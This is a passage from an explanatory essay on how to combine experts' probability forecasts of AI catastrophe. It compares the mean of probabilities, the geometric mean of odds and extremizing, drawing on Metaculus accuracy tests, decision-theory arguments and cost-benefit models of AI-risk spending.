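If all five experts started at 1%, three have found evidence that doom is more likely than they thought, and only one has found evidence against it. If they started at 10%, three have found evidence against it. The formula's results for these two starting points differ by a factor of about 1,000, although the forecasts are the same. The formula agrees with the geometric mean of odds only if the experts started at 4.0%, because then the evidence for and against doom cancels out. Surveys of AI risk don't usually ask for people's starting probabilities, and the experts may not have shared one.

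Tammet and colleagues also simulated the loss from using each rule in the wrong situation. A bettor divides their money between "yes" and "no" according to the pooled probability. The loss is how far the bettor's wealth falls behind that of someone who knows the correct probability, measured in bits per bet, where one bit is a factor of two.

| Situation | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds | Product of the odds |
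|---|---|---|---|
| One of two rival cases applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence, starting point of 50% | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, with both log-odds doubled | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

A loss of 0.089 bits per bet leaves the bettor with about 54% of the other person's wealth after ten bets. The two averages are never far apart in the table, and the larger losses come from averaging forecasts whose odds should be multiplied, or multiplying the odds of forecasts that should be averaged. The table probably understates how much the choice of average matters for AI risk, because all the forecasts in the second row were between 5% and 95%, and the two averages differ much more for very small probabilities.

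AI experts are unlikely to fit any row exactly, because they have read many of the same papers but each also has some evidence or experience of their own. Tammet and colleagues simulated a simple version of this, in which two sources shared one observation and each also had one of its own. The best fixed multiplier for the log-odds was a little higher than the one used in an average and well below the one used in a product, but it still lost 0.044 bits per bet. No fixed multiplier can be exact here, because the right adjustment depends on each source's observations.

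### Three cards

Toby Ord gave an example in which every average fails. Someone deals a Jack, a Queen and a King to three players, A, B and C, and the highest card wins. A and B each look at their own card and privately write down the probability that C will win. Both write 50%. This means neither has the King, so C is certain to win, but any average of their two probabilities is 50%.

A would have written 0% if A had the King, so A doesn't have it. For the same reason, B doesn't have it either. C must therefore have the King and is certain to win, but any average of A's and B's 50% estimates is still 50%.

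Multiplying the odds doesn't solve this either. C started with a one-in-three chance of having the King, and the formula for independent evidence raises that to 67%. But the evidence isn't independent, because if C doesn't have the King, then A or B must. Each player's forecast is correct but quite uninformative on its own, and the forecasts together show who has the King.

Something similar could happen with AI risk. Suppose two safeguards protect against a catastrophe, each has a 1% chance of failing, and the catastrophe happens if and only if both fail. One expert discovers that the first safeguard doesn't work and raises their forecast to 1%, the chance that the second fails too. Another expert discovers that the second safeguard doesn't work and also says 1%. Any average of their forecasts is 1%, but anyone who knew what both experts had found would be certain of the catastrophe.

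Ord concluded that no formula using only a list of forecasts can be right in general. Sevilla agreed that a formula needs further assumptions, but thought that the card example involved an unusual dependence between the forecasts. He later pointed to Neyman's condition that the forecasts be substitutes, which roughly means that each additional forecast adds less value than the one before. The card example does not meet this condition.

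The card example violates the condition. Before anyone looks, the best forecast for C is one in three, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.222. Hearing from A reduces the expected penalty to 0.167, and then hearing from B reduces it to 0, so the second forecast reduces it three times as much as the first. The experts with the broken safeguards are in the same position, since neither discovery means much without the other.

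Sevilla thinks that the condition often holds in practice and that pooling can then work well. But the condition doesn't guarantee that an average is right. Suppose two experts start at 50%, and each receives an independent clue that is right three times out of four. The first forecast reduces the expected Brier penalty from 0.25 to 0.1875, and the second reduces it to 0.15. The second forecast reduces the penalty by less, so the condition holds. But if both clues point against the event, both experts say 25%, so any average of their forecasts is also 25%, while the right answer is 10%.

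## Which rule has been more accurate on questions that have been settled?

The theoretical arguments depend on how the experts arrived at their forecasts, which an analyst often can't find out. The analyst can instead apply each rule to old forecasts whose outcomes are known and score the results. In tests on human forecasts, the geometric mean of odds has usually scored slightly better than the mean of probabilities. Most of that advantage disappears if the analyst pushes both averages further from 50%. The test with the most questions also had no forecasts below 1%.

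### Trivia and geopolitics

David Seaver's 1978 experiment, with 11 groups of four people and 100 trivia questions, found that the mean of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds performed about equally well. But the forecasts were between 5% and 95%, where the two averages are usually close together, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a difference in accuracy.

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) was a larger study, using forecasts by more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events. According to Jaime Sevilla's summary, the geometric mean of odds clearly beat both the mean of probabilities and the median, although some more complex methods beat it. An "extremized" geometric mean of odds, which moves the result further from 50%, had the best Brier score.

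The extremized method assumes that forecasts follow a particular statistical distribution. Sevilla notes in *Aggregating forecasts* that the real forecasts didn't follow that distribution, but that the method still performed best. When he first recommended the geometric mean of odds in September 2021, this study was the only direct evidence he cited for it.

### 847 questions from Metaculus

Simon M, a reader of that recommendation, soon ran a bigger test on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events. Half of the questions had 78 or more forecasters. Simon M pooled the forecasts on each question in several ways, first with equal weights and then with more weight on recent forecasts. Lower scores are better.

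| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights | Brier, weighted by recency | Log, weighted by recency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.128 | 0.409 | 0.114 | 0.368 |

The mean of probabilities came last on both scores. Neyman's theory links the mean to the Brier score and the geometric mean of odds to the log score, but he said he would have expected the geometric mean of odds to do better on both.

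The differences between the rules are small, however. All four had far better Brier scores than the score of about 0.23 that someone would have got by answering 36% every time, which is roughly how often Metaculus questions resolved "yes". Weighting mattered more than the choice of rule. With equal weights, switching from the mean to the best rule lowered the Brier score by 0.010, while giving recent forecasts more weight lowered the mean's score by 0.016.

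The geometric mean of probabilities came first, which is surprising because it gives inconsistent answers for an event and its opposite. Simon M explained that Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance of "yes", and this rule gives lower figures than the geometric mean of odds. Sevilla checked the explanation by reversing every question so that the rule pooled the probabilities of "no", and its accuracy fell significantly. When he later reran the original test, the geometric mean of probabilities was no longer more accurate than the geometric mean of odds, and he stopped recommending it.

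The order of the other three rules has been more stable. On the 330 most recent questions in a later version of Simon M's test, again weighted by recency, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.090, the median 0.091 and the mean 0.094.

### Extremizing

Extremizing means multiplying the pooled log-odds by a factor above 1. With a factor of 2, a pooled forecast of 30% (odds of 3 to 7) becomes 15.5% (odds of 9 to 49), and a forecast of 70% becomes 84.5%.

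Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why moving a pooled forecast away from 50% can make it more accurate. One reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best possible estimate is 99%, a forecaster can be too high by at most one percentage point but too low by as many as 99. Random errors therefore pull the mean of probabilities toward 50%, but not the median or, arguably, the average of log-odds.

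The other reason, which applies to all three, is that each forecaster has only part of the available evidence and, knowing this, stays closer to 50% than the full evidence would justify. For example, the two experts each moved from 50% to 25% on independent evidence, and extremizing their average by a factor of 2 gives the correct 10%.

Baron and colleagues tested this on 80 yes-or-no questions from the first year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They divided the forecasters on each question by self-rated expertise and looked for the factor that gave each group's pooled forecasts the best Brier score.

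| Self-rated expertise | Rule | Brier score before extremizing | Best factor | Brier score after extremizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Mean of probabilities | 0.187 | 2.43 | 0.148 |
| Higher | Median | 0.176 | 1.78 | 0.160 |
| Lower | Mean of probabilities | 0.196 | 3.08 | 0.139 |
| Lower | Median | 0.184 | 2.34 | 0.153 |

The less expert forecasters needed a larger factor, as expected if they knew they were missing more of the evidence. The median needed a smaller factor than the mean because errors near the ends of the scale don't distort it.

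The median scored better than the mean before extremizing and worse afterward. So the rule that is more accurate as a plain average can be less accurate once its forecasts are extremized.

But extremizing doesn't always help. Baron and colleagues later found cases where the best factor was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme.

### Who chooses the factor, and when?

Baron and colleagues chose these factors using the same questions they then scored, which gave the factors the advantage of hindsight. Leaving out one question at a time barely changed the factors, so no single question was responsible for them. But that doesn't show the same factors would work for other forecasters or in other years. Sevilla made the same criticism of the 2014 study of 69 events.

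On Metaculus, whether extremizing helped depended on the factor. Simon M extremized the recency-weighted geometric mean of odds by a factor of 2.5. The Brier score hardly changed, but the log score worsened from 0.370 to 0.386. At Neyman's suggestion, Sevilla then tried a factor of 1.5, and the extremized forecast scored better than all the others.

Simon M wasn't persuaded, because some extremizing factor would always have improved past forecasts unless they were perfectly calibrated. By Metaculus's own measure, its users had been 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% since, so a factor that suited the old questions could easily be too large for new ones. Simon M also thought extremizing made less sense when forecasters could see one another's forecasts, because they would then share more of their information.

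Sevilla proposed choosing the factor that would have worked best on the last 100 questions and applying it to the next 100. He gave this about a 70% chance of beating the plain geometric mean of odds. Simon M tried a rolling version on roughly 200 recent questions, found almost no difference between the two, and offered to bet against Sevilla at those odds.

A factor derived from theory avoids the problem of hindsight. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden look for the factor that performs best when an adversary chooses what each expert knows to make the pooled estimate as inaccurate as possible. They assume a version of the condition that each additional forecast adds less than the one before. The best factor approaches the square root of 3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows.

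Their method also moves the estimate away from the experts' starting point, which need not be 50%. Applied to log-odds, it is

pooled log-odds = b + d × (average log-odds − b),

where d is the factor and b is the log-odds of the starting point. If the starting point is 50%, b is 0 and this is ordinary extremizing.

Sevilla tried the method on 899 Metaculus questions, weighting forecasts by recency.

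| Method | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| The same, with the best factor in hindsight (1.55) | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, starting point of 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, starting point of 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The theoretical factor did as well as the one chosen in hindsight, which convinced Sevilla to recommend extremizing. The last row is less impressive than it looks, because 36% is the share of these same questions that resolved "yes", which nobody knew in advance. Sevilla acknowledged this but found signs that the share had been fairly stable over time.

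Neyman was more cautious. He and Roughgarden had developed the method for estimating quantities, not log-odds, and he wasn't sure what the starting point should mean for a probability. He thought the factor should ultimately come from data.

The starting point matters a great deal for AI catastrophe, as it does in the formula for independent evidence. The table shows the geometric mean of odds for the panel of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%, extremized by a factor of 1.5.

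| Starting point | Extremized forecast |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.9% |
| 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 0.9% |

An analyst who extremizes from 50%, as most studies do, treats every forecast below 50% as evidence against catastrophe. That is a strange way to read an expert who gives a 20% chance to something that has never happened. On Metaculus, an analyst can estimate the starting point from hundreds of resolved questions, but there is no such record for AI catastrophe.

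### Did the geometric mean of odds win only by being more extreme?

Mennen disputed Sevilla's interpretation of the tests. The geometric mean of odds is nearly always further from 50% than the mean of probabilities, so it would have done better if the forecasters were underconfident, even if it had no other merit. Mennen expected the geometric mean's lead to vanish once each average was extremized by the factor that made it most accurate.

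Sevilla tested this on Metaculus questions with factors from 1 to 3, in steps of 0.05. With each average at its best factor, the Brier scores were the same, but the geometric mean of odds still had the better log score. The scores from his later test on 899 questions, weighted by recency, show how much of that lead remained.

| Score | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds | Difference |
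|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, not extremized | 0.122 | 0.116 | 0.006 |
| Brier, extremized | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.001 |
| Log, not extremized | 0.392 | 0.370 | 0.022 |
| Log, extremized | 0.355 | 0.350 | 0.005 |

Extremizing removed about four-fifths of the lead on both scores, so Mennen was mostly right. Sevilla took the remaining difference in the log score as a sign that the geometric mean of odds handles extreme forecasts better. He may be right, but the difference is small (0.005), and he chose both extremizing factors in hindsight.

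The result also means that the case for the geometric mean of odds depends partly on whether the forecasters are underconfident. If a group's forecasts are already too extreme, the mean of probabilities could do better because it is more moderate.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The most recent comparison on human forecasts is by Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*. They used forecasts from later seasons of the same IARPA tournament, which are now more than ten years old. For each question, they pooled the first 30 forecasts from people who had been active enough to have a track record. The median generally had a better Brier score than the mean. The study didn't include the geometric mean of odds.

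It did find again that selecting forecasters improved the pooled forecasts. Keeping only the ten or twenty who were most accurate in the previous season helped, and so did choosing those whose written explanations a language model rated highly. Both methods helped the mean more than the median, which outliers had affected less to begin with.

Other recent tests pool forecasts by language models. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.1140 for the mean of ten forecasts and 0.1138 for the median. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, averaging the log-odds of repeated runs didn't consistently beat averaging their probabilities. Both papers pool forecasts from a single system, which probably differ too little for the choice of rule to matter much.

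In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) pooled forecasts by different models from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects open questions and scores the answers once the outcomes are known. They sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups that had answered the same questions. In each group, they tested whether two weaker models together could match or beat the strongest model's Brier score. There were 1,121 such pairs.

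| Result for the 1,121 pairs | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights: matched or beat the strongest model | 6.2% | 4.6% |
| Equal weights: came within 5% of its score, or better | 30.8% | 33.5% |
| Equal weights: matched or beat both models in the pair | 65.7% | 61.5% |
| Learned weights: matched or beat the strongest model | 28.1% | 7.5% |
| Learned weights: came within 5% of its score, or better | 65.1% | 41.7% |

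With equal weights, neither average is clearly more accurate. With weights learned from other questions, averaging probabilities is much more accurate, but this may have more to do with correcting bias than with the choice between probabilities and log-odds. The learned weights needn't add up to 1, so averaging probabilities can lower every forecast. For example, with weights of 0.4 and 0.4, two forecasts of 50% combine to give 40%. Averaging log-odds would give 50% whatever the weights, because the log-odds of 50% are zero. If the models tend to overestimate the chance of "yes", only averaging probabilities can fully correct for it.

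### Does the record apply to extinction by AI?

The forecasts in Simon M's test were whole percentages from 1% to 99%, so nobody could enter a probability below 1%. But at least half of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the probability of extinction by AI below 1%, and such forecasts are the main reason the two averages differ so much on AI risk.

At most, then, the Metaculus results support taking the geometric mean of odds after raising any forecast below 1% to 1%. On the panel of five, this gives 6.3% instead of 4.0%, and the result stays at 6.3% however far below 1% the most skeptical expert's forecast is.

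Testing the rules on much smaller probabilities would take a very large number of questions, because so few of the events would happen. Among 1,000 unrelated events, about ten should happen if each has a 1% chance, and about one if each has a 0.1% chance. For probabilities near one in a million, only about one event in a million should happen.

One of Sevilla's readers suggested repeating the Metaculus test on questions where forecasters strongly disagreed, since the choice of rule matters most there. The results would be more relevant to AI risk than an average over all questions, since the rules presumably produce similar probabilities for many of them.

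How often the events happened also affects which rule scores better. On the panel of five, the geometric mean of odds (4.0%) scores better than the mean of probabilities (15.2%) unless the catastrophe happens. Over many questions with the same forecasts, the geometric mean of odds would have the better Brier score if fewer than 9.6% of the events happened, and the better log score if fewer than 8.5% did. So rules that give low figures, as the geometric mean of probabilities did on Metaculus, will have an advantage on questions that mostly resolve "no".

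We don't know that frequency for human extinction. If anyone is here to score an extinction forecast after its deadline, extinction didn't happen, so the lowest forecast always scores best, whether or not it was reasonable.

Forecasts of AI progress have erred in the opposite direction. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had come due. Three were about scores on AI benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another was about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, and two averages of those probabilities.

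| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 15.4% | 14.3% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 16.1% | 13.9% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 31.8% | 30.6% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 5.5% | 4.5% |

The mean of probabilities does better on all four questions, because both groups underestimated progress and the mean gives the higher figure each time. Extremizing would have made the forecasts less accurate. A factor of 1.5, which worked well on Metaculus, would have lowered the 4.5% for the Olympiad to 1.0%. Four closely related questions are far too few to show that the mean is the better rule for AI, but they do show that a rule's record can depend on whether a particular group of forecasters tends to guess too high or too low.

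*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. The results fell in the far upper tail of their predictions.

The experts did less badly than the superforecasters on AI progress, but this is only weak support for giving more weight to their higher forecasts of extinction. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their forecasts of existential risk were all close to zero. Someone who correctly predicts how fast AI will improve can also still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone. Weighting forecasts by past accuracy helped more than any change of rule on Metaculus, but it would therefore do little to settle the disagreement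 about extinction.

The tournament is also a weak test of pooling. The median beat individual participants, but the institute didn't report how it compared with the mean or the geometric mean of odds. There was some evidence that the median beat a simple algorithm that predicts no change, but no evidence that it beat one that extends the current trend. These algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

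A rule's good record on short-run questions is most useful if the new forecasts are made in the same way as the old ones. Tammet and colleagues point out that researchers who pool language models' answers usually choose a rule by its benchmark results, without modeling how the answers depend on one another. Choosing a rule for AI risk by its record on Metaculus has the same problem. Metaculus users usually forecast events that were near enough in time for news and past frequencies to help, while experts on extinction have mostly theoretical arguments, which many of them learned from one another.

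The next tournament questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a probability of 1% and domain experts 9%. The outcome will help show which group understood AI progress better, but it will provide little evidence about which average is more accurate, because the mean of the two probabilities (5%) is close to their geometric mean of odds (3.1%).

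## Which average should guide a decision with high stakes?

Toby Ord doubted that Brier and log scores are the right test of a pooling rule for someone who has to act on the result. Such a person usually compares expected values: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Expected value is linear in probability, so a 2% chance of a prize is worth twice as much as a 1% chance. For n equally trusted experts and a prize worth V,

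(p₁V + p₂V + … + pₙV)/n = V × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n.

If a bet pays a fixed prize when a catastrophe happens, the average of the experts' expected values for the bet always equals the prize multiplied by the mean of their probabilities. Using the geometric mean of odds instead gives a lower value whenever the experts disagree about a small risk.

### A sure 10 or a chance of 500

In Ord's example, you can take a sure 10 or gamble on a prize of 500. One expert puts the chance of winning at 10% and another at 0.1%, so the first values the gamble at 50 and the second at 0.5, for an average of 25.25. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of winning is at least 2%. It therefore is worth taking if you use the mean of probabilities, which is 5.05%, but not if you use the geometric mean of odds, which gives 1.04%.

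| Second expert's forecast | Prize | Value using the mean of probabilities | Value using the geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 25.25 | 5.2 |
| One in a billion | 500 | 25 | 0.005 |
| One in a billion | 500,000 | 25,000 | 5.3 |

In the last row, using the geometric mean of odds, you would choose the sure 10 over a gamble for 500,000, even though one of the two experts gives the gamble a 10% chance of success. Ord called this "crazy". He thought you should take the gamble however low the second expert's probability is, because there is still a fair chance that the first expert is right. If the second expert's probability is exactly zero, the geometric mean of odds is also zero, which makes a prize of any size worthless.

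Mennen makes a similar argument in *Average probabilities, not log odds*. One expert might say 1% or 3%, and another might say 0.01% or one in a billion. If the stakes are high enough for these differences to matter, Mennen thinks the first expert's answer should count for more, since that expert may know why others give tiny figures and may have good reason to disagree. The mean of probabilities fits this view because it depends mostly on the higher forecast.

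### Is one in a billion a believable forecast?

Ord also imagined two surveyors who estimate the chance that your holiday rental will collapse tonight. One says 50% and the other says one in 10 trillion. Ord wouldn't stay there, even though the geometric mean of their odds is only about one in 3 million.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that calibrated experts almost never disagree this much unless one of them has effectively seen the answer or something has gone badly wrong. If the second surveyor were willing to bet heavily at those odds, Sempere would take the forecast very seriously and consider the geometric mean appropriate. He accepted that the mean of probabilities might be safer when experts can be catastrophically wrong.

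The surveyors' numbers are absurd. A building with a one in 10 trillion risk of collapsing each night would have a more than 99% chance of standing for 100 million years. The mean isn't believable either, because nobody who knows how rarely rentals collapse would put tonight's risk at 25%. The sensible response is to ask the surveyors what they found.

Ord replied that scientists often do report such figures. They build a model, calculate a probability of one in a trillion, and report it without allowing for errors in the model. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for making that allowance. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the scientists' argument is sound, then

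P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. That adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about a thousand times the reported figure. Ord and colleagues consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

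Correcting the second expert's forecast in this way, from one in a billion to one in a million, reverses one of the two refusals. The geometric mean of odds rises to 0.033%, so the prize of 500,000 has an expected value of about 167 and that gamble becomes worth taking. The prize of 500 has an expected value of only 0.17, so that gamble is still refused. Sempere is right that bad inputs cause the most extreme results, but fixing them doesn't make the two averages agree.

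The correction can also matter for AI risk. Suppose the panel's forecasts are 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%, and the most skeptical expert has overlooked a 5% chance that their argument is flawed. If the risk would be 10% given a flawed argument, their forecast should be about 0.6%. Correcting it raises the geometric mean of odds from 4.0% to 5.7%, but the mean of probabilities only from 15.2% to 15.3%.

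### How long will an institution last?

Ord gave another example in which the mean of probabilities seems to do badly. Two experts put an institution's annual risk of failure at 10% and 0.1%, and the value of a decision is proportional to how long the institution lasts. If the annual risk is a constant p, the expected lifespan is 1/p years, so one expert expects 10 years and the other 1,000. Ord thought it best to average these lifespans, which gives 505 years.

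| Average | Annual risk | Expected lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 5.05% | 19.8 years |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.04% | 96 years |
| Harmonic mean of probabilities | 0.198% | 505 years |

The harmonic mean is one divided by the average of the 1/p values. It is close to the lower forecast because the expert who gives that forecast expects much longer survival.

The right average appears to depend on the question only because the calculation uses the same annual risk for every year. As one reader pointed out, this ignores that each year the institution survives is evidence for the lower estimate. Someone who starts with equal trust in both experts should put the annual risk at 5.05% in the first year, 2.7% after ten years of survival and 0.15% after fifty. With this falling risk, the expected lifespan is 505 years. The mean of probabilities therefore gives the right risk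 for the first year, but that figure should not be used for every later year.

The same mistake can greatly inflate a long-run forecast of catastrophe. If the two experts' annual risks apply to each of the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, they compound to nearly 100% and 7.5%, which average 54%. Compounding the average annual risk of 5.05% instead gives 98%.

### Choosing the average to fit the purpose

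The averages in these examples are all f-means. To calculate one, choose a function f, apply it to each forecast, average the results and then reverse the function:

f-mean = f⁻¹((f(p₁) + f(p₂) + … + f(pₙ))/n).

| Function f(p) | Resulting average | Result for 10% and 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| p | Mean of probabilities | 5.05% |
| ln(p/(1 − p)) | Geometric mean of odds | 1.04% |
| ln p | Geometric mean of probabilities | 1.00% |
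| 1/p | Harmonic mean | 0.198% |

If an option's value is proportional to f(p), its value at the f-mean equals the average of the values the experts would give it. A prize is worth an amount proportional to p, which leads to the mean of probabilities, and a constant-risk lifespan is 1/p, which leads to the harmonic mean. By this reasoning, the geometric mean of odds would suit a payoff proportional to the log-odds, and few real payoffs are. (Extremizing isn't an f-mean. If every expert says 20%, every f-mean is 20%, but an extremized forecast usually isn't.)

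A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* proposed roughly this rule of thumb: average on the natural scale of the quantity you care about, using probabilities for bets and log-odds for forecasts that someone will score. A reply noted that a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier or log score, rewards people for reporting the probability they would bet on, so a scored forecast needn't differ from a betting probability.

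Sevilla rejected changing the average to fit the purpose. In his view, the experts' forecasts are evidence about the event, and the ideal pooled figure is the event's probability given that evidence. This probability is the same whether someone uses it to buy insurance or to write an article. A cautious person may act as if the risk were higher, but that is a separate decision, which they could make with any method of averaging.

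Sevilla's principle is sound, and the institution example fits it because one set of beliefs gives both the 5.05% first-year risk and the 505-year lifespan. The principle also limits the expected-value argument for the mean. Expected value is linear in any probability, including one from the geometric mean of odds. Averaging the experts' expected values is right under the mixture model with equal weights, but a larger prize doesn't make that model more likely to be true.

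### Pool first, then average what remains uncertain

Ross Rheingans-Yoo tried to use both averages, at different stages. He would pool experts' forecasts with the geometric mean of odds to form a belief, and treat that belief as a range of possibilities. Before betting, he would take the ordinary mean over the range.

A bet shows why he wanted the second step. You win only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, each equally likely. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. A win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, so you need a chance above 20% to come out ahead on average.

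| Chance of winning | Average result of the bet |
|---|---|
| 1% | lose $19 |
| 49% | gain $29 |
| 25% (mean of probabilities) | gain $5 |
| 9.0% (geometric mean of odds) | lose $11 |

The bet really is worth $5, because the two cases are equally likely and their results average $5. The geometric mean of odds would wrongly turn it down. (Rheingans-Yoo gave 9.85% for this average, but that is the pooled odds, 0.0985 to 1, before converting them to a probability.)

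He also applied the method to three experts who give odds of 1 to 1,000, 1 to 100 and 1 to 10. The geometric mean of these odds is 1 to 100, and he described the resulting belief as about 1% with a "standard deviation" of a factor of 6.5 in either direction. He put the ordinary mean of this belief at about 1.4%. He would therefore accept a bet that wins $98.80 or loses $1.20, which breaks even at a probability of 1.2%. His 1.4% seems too low for such a wide range. If the belief follows a bell curve on the log-odds scale with that spread, its mean is nearly 4%, slightly above the 3.4% mean of the three experts' probabilities.

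So the second step can undo the first. The table shows the method applied to the panel of five, again using a bell curve centered on their average log-odds.

| Uncertainty that remains after pooling | Probability to act on |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0% |
| Standard deviation of 1.2 in log-odds | 7.0% |
| Standard deviation of 2.4 in log-odds | 14.5% |

The panel's own forecasts have a standard deviation of 2.4. Someone who thinks the truth could lie anywhere the experts' forecasts do will act on 14.5%, almost the same as the panel's mean of 15.2%. A standard deviation of 1.2 is roughly the standard error, which suits the random-error model. Under that model, adding experts would bring the result closer to the geometric mean of odds.

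The two-step view is therefore more a way to judge how unsure the experts' disagreement should leave us than a compromise between two formulas. For AI catastrophe, months of discussion hardly narrowed the disagreement among forecasters, so a small remaining uncertainty is hard to justify. That favors acting on a figure much closer to the mean of the probabilities.

### A board that loses money by averaging

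Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, show how a group that acts on the mean of its members' probabilities can be certain to lose money. The board of an invented company, Acme Corp, has two equal blocs. One gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, and the other reverses these figures. Both blocs consider the two outcomes independent.

1. A broker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both blocs give this a 5/9 chance, so the bet is worth about $20,560, and the board accepts.
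2. The anvil factory fails. The broker now offers a bet that costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The blocs' average for this is 1/2, so the bet is worth $18,500, and the board accepts again.

The board has paid $38,000, and exactly one of the bets will pay $37,000. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the broker would have offered the opposite second bet, with the same result.

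Pooling the blocs' probabilities geometrically over the four combinations of success and failure gives each combination a probability of 1/4, which avoids the trap. The chance that exactly one factory succeeds is then 1/2, so the first bet is worth only $18,500 and the board turns it down. But every member puts that chance at 5/9, so the board's decision goes against the judgment of all its members.

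Mennen's remedy of reweighting the experts after the news also works here. The bloc that expected the anvil factory to fail now gets 2/3 of the weight. This lowers the balloon factory's chance of failure to 4/9 and the value of the second bet to about $16,400, so the board refuses the bet. The remedy requires the board to remember what each bloc predicted. Dietrich (2021) notes in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that weights based only on the members' current opinions can't solve the problem unless one member gets all the weight.

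Dietrich proves a broader result about groups whose members may differ in both beliefs and values. Under some mild further conditions, a group that maximizes expected utility and updates correctly on shared information must average its members' values linearly and their beliefs geometrically. An earlier theorem by Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler supports averaging both linearly but doesn't require the group to update correctly.

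Dietrich's theorem is a serious argument for geometric pooling in a committee that will make many decisions as news arrives and won't reweight its members. It is less useful to an analyst with a single list of p(doom) figures. The theorem requires at least three possible states of the world. With only two, such as catastrophe and no catastrophe, its conditions also allow linear averaging of beliefs.

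### A budget for reducing AI risk

If a program's only benefit is to remove a fixed share of a risk, its value is proportional to the risk. For the panel of five, one average is 3.8 times the other, so the program's estimated value also differs by a factor of 3.8. Sevilla originally thought the choice of average would seldom matter much in a cost-benefit analysis, because the pooled probabilities usually differ by only a few percentage points.

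US government agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses this figure to estimate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Suppose a program would remove one hundredth of the risk of AI catastrophe, and treat catastrophe as death for simplicity. The program is worth $15,200 per person at the panel's mean of 15.2%, and about $4,000 at its geometric mean of odds of 4.0%. If it costs $10,000 per person, it is worth funding only at the mean. If it costs $2,000, it is worth funding at either average. The choice of average changes the decision only when the probability at which the program breaks even lies between the two averages.

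In many cases, the choice of average may not affect the decision. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, argues that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they count only people alive today. The risk estimates needn't be precise, because it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value. Jones reaches a similar conclusion about AI. He told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and suggested at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

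Deciding how much to spend in total is different from deciding whether one program is worthwhile, because each extra dollar buys less safety than the last and leaves people with less to spend on other things. In Jones's model, optimal spending is zero if the risk is 0.1%, 8.3% of GDP a year if it is 0.5%, 15.8% if it is 1% and 23.2% if it is 2%. These figures assume that spending lasts ten years, that at most half of the risk can be removed, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Solving his equation for the panel gives the following results.

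| Risk | Whose figure | Optimal spending per year, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | First expert | 0% |
| 1% | Second expert | 16% |
| 5% | Third expert | 33% |
| 20% | Fourth expert | 46% |
| 50% | Fifth expert | 55% |
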